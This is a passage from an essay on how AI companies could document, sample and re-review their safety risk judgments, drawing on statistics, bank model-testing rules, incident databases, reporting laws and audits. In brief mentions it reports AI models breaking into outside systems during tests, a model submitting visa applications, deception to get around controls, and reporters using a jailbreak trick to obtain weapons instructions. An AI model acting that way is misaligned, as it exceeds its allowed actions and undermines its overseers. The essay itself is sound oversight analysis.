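If the company used private feedback, an outside reviewer would give Cole the six files with comments, along with the expected figure of 6.4. Cole could learn from the errors without having to defend them in front of colleagues. Most surgeons seem to want something like this. In one questionnaire cited in *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, 90 percent of heart and chest surgeons thought hospitals should collect individual results but not publish them.

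Private feedback may also have less effect than public scores. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post, concludes from two studies that only public report cards changed both the quality of care and the choice of patients. An approver who ignored private comments could keep making the same mistakes. Private scores may also become public. After the British surgeons' society withheld exact death rates, the Guardian requested them from hospitals under freedom of information law and published figures for individual surgeons.

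The third design compares the methods behind the ratings, regardless of who gave them. Suppose the approvers relied on a short test for 24 of the hard cases and, for the other 20, on a longer test that gave the model tools and several days to work. All three approvers used both tests.

| Method used for hard cases | Low-risk calls | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short test | 24 | 8 (33%) |
| Long test | 20 | 1 (5%) |

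If the two tests were equally good, the long one would come out this far ahead only about 2 percent of the time. If the approvers had used the long test for every hard case, and its error rate had stayed at 5 percent, they would have made about four errors instead of 11. Comparing Adams with Cole would not have revealed this. The company should still check whether the approvers saved the long test for easier files, and it could prevent this next year by assigning tests at random.

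Scoring a method works better when every file records the same things. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad estimates of risk with 64 specific factors that an assessor can document or verify. They wrote their list for organizations outside the technology industry, but an AI company could write its own and then check which answers most often turned out to be false.

Scoring only the method would miss an approver who had stopped reading the files, and scoring only the team would hide one careless member among careful ones. On this evidence, the company would do best to publish the comparison of methods to all staff and give each approver their own results privately. The outside reviewer could tell the board about an individual only if that person's errors exceeded the expected number by a margin set in advance. The original file would still name the approver who signed it.

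## The records and sample sizes an AI company would need

The comparison of Adams, Brook and Cole depended on 120 files that all recorded the same kinds of information. No AI company has published a comparable set, and a company that wanted to build one would find little guidance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys the unsolved problems in managing risks from the most capable AI systems, from planning to mitigation. It leaves out recording, reporting, monitoring and review to keep the survey manageable, although most general risk management standards include them.

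### The record of one decision

We can use the invented coding assistant, whose monitor turned out to cover only one of the company's two products, to test what to write down. The company could have made this record on March 1, the day of release.

| Field | Entry for the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Model build 212, with exact copies of its instructions, tools and filter settings |
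| Exact claim | The assistant will not permanently destroy a customer's data |
| Probability and time span | 2 percent chance of at least one such loss between March 1 and the end of next February. Stronger safeguards start at 5 percent |
| Premises | (1) The assistant deleted nothing without permission in 400 test sessions; logs attached. (2) The monitor reads every customer session; an engineer said so, and nobody has checked |
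| Safeguards assumed | The monitor can halt any session. No human confirms deletions |
| Who has access | Customers of the web product and the desktop product, both monitored. 40 staff testers, not monitored |
| Dissent | Estimates before discussion: 1, 2 and 7 percent. The person who said 7 thought 400 sessions were too few |
| Signatories | Drafter and approver, by name. The approver received the evidence on February 26 |
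| Resolution criterion | A loss counts if the assistant deleted or overwrote a file without permission and nobody could restore it within seven days. Two engineers from another team decide from the logs |
| 90-day question | 10 percent chance that outside testers get the assistant to delete a file without permission by May 30 |
| Review dates | March 8 for premise 2, May 30 for the 90-day question, next March 1 for everything |

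The approver accepted the second premise on an engineer's word. The March 8 check needs only two counts, the sessions the monitor read and the sessions customers ran. If those were 60,000 and 100,000, the company would have found the gap after a week instead of a year.

The row on access is meant to catch omissions, such as the contractors missing from Anthropic's February report. A group of 50,000 people is hard to leave out if someone fills in this row from the system's list of accounts rather than from memory.

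The resolution criterion determines only whether a loss happened. But with separate estimates from many files, the company could tell whether the colleague who said 7 percent tends to be more accurate than the approver.

The company also needs a way to prove that nobody changed the file after the approver signed it. On the day of signing, it can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, and give it to an outside auditor. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but the auditor can later use it to confirm that the file is the one the approver signed.

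Staff are unlikely to fill in eleven fields each time a colleague wants to run a test, so small decisions could use a shorter form that records the version, the claim, a probability, the main premise, the signer and an expiry date. The expiry date matters most for exemptions from safeguards, because when an exemption lapses after six months, someone has to check who is still using it.

### Six large decisions and 800 small ones

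A company that develops the most capable AI models makes only a few major release decisions a year. It makes far more small ones, such as letting staff use a model for a new task, approving the setup of a test, or exempting some users from a filter. These small decisions can also do a lot of damage. A single setting caused the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and the company's models broke into outside systems because someone had misconfigured the tests.

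Suppose a company makes six large decisions and 800 small ones a year. It rechecks all of the large ones and a random 160 of the small ones that approvers rated low-risk. An error here is again a low-risk classification that reviewers re-rate above the line. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* rechecked calls is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Someone with a true error rate of 10 percent has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, chance of making 30 calls without an error. A perfect record therefore only just rules out a 10 percent error rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and a rate of 9 percent would still be plausible. Ruling out much lower rates takes many more calls.

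| To show that the error rate is below | Calls needed, with no errors | At 6 a year | At 160 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 years | 2 months |
| 5% | 59 | 10 years | 4 to 5 months |
| 2% | 149 | 25 years | 11 months |
| 1% | 299 | 50 years | 22 months |

The company could measure an error rate for its small decisions within a year. Measuring one for its large decisions would take so long that the early results would be about models it had retired and probably approvers who had left.

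A company can still learn more from each large decision by attaching narrow questions to it, like the one about outside testers. Ten questions on each of six releases would give 60 results a year. These give less information than 60 unrelated results, because an approver who misjudges one safeguard has probably misjudged others on the same model. If the correlation between errors on the same release is 0.2, a standard correction divides the 60 by 1 + 9 × 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 21 unrelated results.

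Companies could also pool their results. If six companies each made six large decisions a year, they would make 36 a year in total and could reach 59 in about 20 months. They would need to use the same form and the same definition of an error, and to share their results with an outsider. The pooled error rate would describe the industry as a whole, so it could look low even if one company was careless.

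### Flagging an approver after 30 calls

Suppose each approver makes 30 low-risk calls, reviewers recheck them all, and the company flags anyone with two or more errors. The company would flag 82 percent of approvers who err 10 percent of the time, but also 12 percent of those who err only 2 percent of the time.

Wrongly flagging good approvers becomes a bigger problem when the company applies the rule to a whole staff. If 20 approvers all err 2 percent of the time, the rule has a 92 percent chance of flagging at least one of them. If instead a fifth of a large group err 10 percent of the time and the rest err 2 percent of the time, about 37 percent of the people flagged will be good approvers who were unlucky.

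The rule is much more accurate with more calls. If each approver made 100 calls and the rule flagged anyone with five or more errors, it would catch 98 percent of the approvers who err 10 percent of the time and wrongly flag 5 percent of the good ones. Someone who handles small decisions might make 100 low-risk calls in a year. A chief executive who signs six releases a year would take almost 17 years to reach 100, so the company can't fairly judge the person with the most authority by counting errors.

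A flag should therefore lead first to a closer look at the person's files and how difficult they were.

### Two errors in a sample of 40

The company in this example rechecks 40 small decisions each quarter. If reviewers find two errors, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 0.6 to 17 percent. The company can't tell from one quarter whether its process is excellent or bad. Four such quarters would give eight errors in 160 decisions and a range of about 2 to 10 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful.

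Detecting an improvement takes longer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that its error rate had halved from 5 to 2.5 percent, the company would need to recheck about 900 decisions from before the change and 900 from after it. At 160 a year, each group would take more than five years. If the error rate halves in the two quarters after a new training course, that is almost certainly too little data to rule out chance.

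Correcting for errors that reviewers miss raises these figures, as it did for the smears. If reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, the estimate rises from 5 to 8.3 percent and the range to between 1 and 28 percent. Missed errors also make bad approvers harder to detect. Someone who errs 10 percent of the time will appear to err only 6 percent of the time, so the two-in-30 rule will flag that person 54 percent of the time instead of 82.

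Reviewers can also call a sound decision wrong. A formula corrects for both problems:

true error rate ≈ (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that reviewers mark as errors. Suppose reviewers mark 5 percent of all decisions as errors. If the false alarm rate is 2 percent and the detection rate is 60 percent, the estimated true error rate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02), or 5.2 percent, because the false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel out. If the false alarm rate is 5 percent, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone could account for every decision the reviewers marked.

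To measure the detection rate, the company could plant files with a known false premise among the real ones. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. An observed error rate of 5 percent could then mean a true error rate of 6 percent or 14 percent, before allowing for sampling error in the 5 percent itself. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Staff who write them will tend to choose false statements, which are easier to invent than omissions.

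### A counting rule from banking

Banks have had a rule of this kind since the late 1990s. If a bank uses its own model to calculate how much capital it needs for trading losses, it forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1 percent of days. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national regulators, published a test of these forecasts. The bank counts the exceptions, the days when it lost more than the forecast, over the past 250 trading days, about a year.

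Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red. Under the original rule, regulators multiplied the forecast loss by at least 3 to set the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier rose step by step through the yellow zone and reached 4 in the red, where regulators presumed that the model was faulty. The bank therefore knew in advance how each count would affect its capital requirement.

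If exceptions are independent of each other, the chance of landing in each zone depends on the true chance of an exception.

| True daily chance of an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as the bank claims | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

The rule almost never puts an accurate bank in the red zone, and it usually catches one that is wrong by a factor of five. But a bank that exceeds its forecast twice as often as it claims still has a 44 percent chance of passing, even with 250 results a year.

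An AI company could copy the zones for its 160 rechecked decisions. If its target is an error rate of 2 percent, it could set green at up to five errors, yellow at six to ten, and red at 11 or more. A company with a true error rate of 2 percent would leave the green zone about 10 percent of the time and reach the red zone about 0.04 percent of the time, much like an accurate bank. A company with a true rate of 10 percent would reach the red zone 93 percent of the time, but one with a true rate of 4 percent would still be in the green zone 38 percent of the time.

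In the yellow zone, the company might double its next sample and explain the errors to the board. In the red zone, it might require a second signature on every low-risk classification until reviewers had found the cause. It should set these consequences before it sees any error counts, since executives who have just received a bad count will find reasons why this year was unusual. British and European banking regulators, for example, softened the consequences of some exceptions when the pandemic shook markets in 2020. This weakened the rule in the year that tested it most, though it may have been sensible, because a lasting penalty for a rare shock could have made the turmoil worse.

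Counting exceptions doesn't measure their size. A bank that loses a dollar more than its forecast and a bank that loses twenty times its forecast each record one exception. An AI company that counted a mislabeled test and a missing bioweapons filter as one error each would have the same problem, so it should report severe errors separately, regardless of which zone its total error count falls in.

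Exceptions also tend to cluster. A bank whose model reacts slowly to a crisis may have four exceptions in one week and none for the rest of the year, and still be rated green. At an AI company, one false belief about a monitor might cause errors in 30 files. The report should include both counts, because counting 30 errors would rate the whole company red for a single mistake, while counting one would hide how many files were affected.

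A bank can also stay in the green zone by always forecasting large losses, though this costs it money because it has to hold more capital. An approver who rates every risk as high passes just as easily, but the company bears the burden.

The committee also asked regulators to look into why exceptions happened. It distinguished bad luck from a basic flaw in the model, such as misreporting the positions of an overseas office. That flaw closely resembles a safeguard that works everywhere except on the contractors' platforms. In both cases, knowing why the failures happened is more informative than knowing how many there were.

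### A schedule for the reviews

A company should re-review large decisions on fixed dates, because there are too few of them to sample. It should pick small decisions for re-review at random, since only a random sample gives an unbiased error rate. When an incident shows that a judgment was wrong, the company should reopen it without waiting for the next quarter's review.

| What prompts the review | What reviewers recheck | When |
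|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Every large decision | After 90 days and after 12 months |
| Random draw | 40 small low-risk decisions and five that approvers rated high | Every quarter, from decisions made six to nine months earlier |
| Incident | Every decision that relied on the failed premise or safeguard | Within 30 days |

The delay of six to nine months allows time for more evidence to appear while the model is probably still in use. The company could also recheck some decisions before they take effect, as US laboratories do with a tenth of their negative smears. The five high ratings are too few to measure excess caution, but they give someone a reason to ask whether a safeguard was necessary.

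A rule that reopens files after an incident should also cover incidents at other companies. Anthropic began searching its transcripts because of a disclosure by OpenAI, and a written rule would have made that search automatic. The company must leave files reopened after an incident out of the random sample's error rate, as laboratories do with slides re-examined in a lookback.

Someone outside the company should draw the random sample from a list that the approvers don't control, such as the company's system logs, which already record when someone deploys a model, opens a test environment or changes a filter. This sample will sometimes include changes with no signed approval, which a sample of signed files would miss. Having many such changes is a more serious problem than inaccurate ratings.

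Two people who took no part in the decision would review each file separately. At first they would see only what the approver could have seen at the time, with names removed. Files that led to trouble would be mixed with files that didn't. Each reviewer would write down a probability and grade the reasoning, while a third person checked the premises against logs. After that, the reviewers would see the later evidence and re-rate the risk as it stood on the original date. If they disagreed about whether the original decision was wrong, another reviewer would decide without knowing how either had voted.

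If the company keeps both numbers from each reviewer, it can see how much the later evidence changed the reviewer's estimate. If a reviewer rates the coding assistant at 3 percent from the March file and 6 percent after reading about the monitor, the approver reasoned fairly well from a false premise. If the reviewer says 6 percent from the March file alone, the approver misjudged the evidence.

The reviews would take only about one full-time job's worth of work, not counting time for the high ratings, the incidents and checking the logs. With two reviewers per decision, 160 small decisions at three hours per reviewer would take 960 hours a year. Six large decisions, each reviewed twice at 40 hours per reviewer per review, would take another 960.

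### What incident databases count

A company that started re-reviewing its safety judgments tomorrow would want an outside base rate for comparison. Public databases of AI incidents, the obvious source, weren't designed to provide one.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* is typical in form. It records an October 2025 NBC News investigation in which reporters used a publicly documented trick to get instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from four OpenAI models. The entry has a date, a description, the companies and models involved, and a link to one news report. A program categorized it and labeled the intent "unintentional", even though the reporters were trying to get the instructions. The entry doesn't include the number of times people used the models, the models' settings, or any signed risk judgment.

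The database groups similar cases as "variants" under the first one reported, so a failure that happened 500 times might appear as one entry. This is reasonable for a library of examples, but it means the number of entries can't be used as the numerator of a failure rate.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label entries built from news articles. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* covers the August 2026 risk report. The monitor labels the entry a "hazard", meaning that harm is plausible, rather than an "incident", on the grounds that no harm had occurred. Yet the entry's summary mentions recent cyber incidents. It doesn't mention the February rating that Anthropic corrected, so someone searching the monitor for mistaken risk judgments would miss one of the few that a company has admitted.

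Companies' own disclosures are better because some of them include a total. Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first transcript search contained a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This is a base rate for test runs, but the mistake was in how people set up the tests, and Anthropic hasn't published how many set-ups it approved. For ratings, a rate can be calculated from its risk reports. The company has revised one of the four ratings it published in February, or 25 percent, with a 95 percent range from 0.6 to 81 percent. The 25 percent is a minimum, since nobody has published a re-rating of all the others.

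### What companies must report

New laws will add to these numbers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody as far as anyone knows, so they may well fall outside this definition. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

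A less noticed part of the California law may be more useful for re-review. Large developers must send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The agency will therefore hold a dated series of risk judgments that the developers can't revise. The public can't see the summaries, but the agency could compare old ones with later evidence. The law also requires a company that redacts its published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years.

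New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines serious incidents more broadly than California does, including serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

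The Trump administration's AI task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications.

These systems use different definitions, so one event could appear in several of them or in none. Adding up the reports would count some events twice. A rise in reports after January could simply mean that more laws are in force.

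None of these systems counts low-risk classifications. They also omit wrong classifications that harmed nobody and decisions that nobody recorded, so even complete incident reporting couldn't establish any company's false omission rate. For now, a company would have to produce its own base rate.

### What the promised audits must cover

Outside auditors could supply some of what the reporting laws leave out. On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers it calls for: internal controls on what a company's models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord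 is voluntary and creates no new legal duty.

In December the companies agreed on dates. They will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to the White House, quoted in the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. They must have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

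Auditors therefore have to assess whether controls work, but nothing in these commitments requires them to open an old risk file. A company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who confirmed in 2027 that every filter was running but did not check whether the ratings the company signed in 2026 were right. The audit might still catch some premise errors if the auditor compared each filter's log with a full list of traffic instead of testing the filter on sample questions.

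The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from strict qualifications, but the objection is sound. It applies especially to re-review, because an auditor who helped design a control has a reason not to conclude that an old rating was wrong to rely on it.

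Paying evaluators is a related problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

A company could still write re-review into its auditor's contract. The auditor could hold the hashes, draw random samples from the system logs, and publish how many ratings reviewers had rechecked and how many they had changed. Desai recommends that audit reports state their scope and what they left out, so readers could at least see whether anyone had looked at past decisions. She also describes a new product from two assurance organizations that retests AI agents every quarter, so auditors can apparently sell reviews on a fixed schedule. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they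 could usefully discuss a common decision record.

### Objections to keeping the records

The company's lawyers may dislike keeping these records. If the coding assistant destroyed a customer's files, the customer's lawyers would ask for the March record and read out a colleague's estimate that the risk was 7 percent. An approver who expects this will write less, or will write with a judge in mind. No US law seems to protect an AI company's internal reviews the way state laws protect a hospital's.

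The company could have its lawyers run the reviews, which might keep the discussions confidential. But showing the results to an outside reviewer can end that protection, and the underlying facts were never protected. US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but many do admit the investigation that led to it. A file that sets out the evidence, the disagreement and the reasons for going ahead may also be a company's best defense, and a company that kept no file would have to explain why. Whether the records help or hurt the company probably depends on how careful it was.

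Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping transcripts than to keeping decision records, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and gives people some rights to have it deleted. These duties can conflict with other legal duties. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, and the order stopped applying to new conversations that September.

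The company can avoid much of the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It could keep transcripts of its own tests for years, since they usually contain little personal data. It could delete most customers' conversations on a normal schedule but keep daily totals of how many sessions each product ran and how many the monitor read. Those totals don't identify anyone, and they would have been enough to reveal the coding assistant's missing monitor. But the company couldn't use them to search old conversations for misuse, as Anthropic did after it found the gap in its filters.

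Approvers have privacy interests too, since an error count attached to a name is personal data. In Europe they could generally ask to see it and have mistakes corrected. This seems more like a benefit than a drawback, because an approver who sees that reviewers marked a call as wrong can point out if the reviewers had the wrong version of the file.

An attacker who obtained a full set of decision records would also learn which premises nobody had checked and which users had no filters. The company could store the records away from its other systems, let outside reviewers read them only on site, and fix each unverified premise before enough accumulated to make the records worth stealing.
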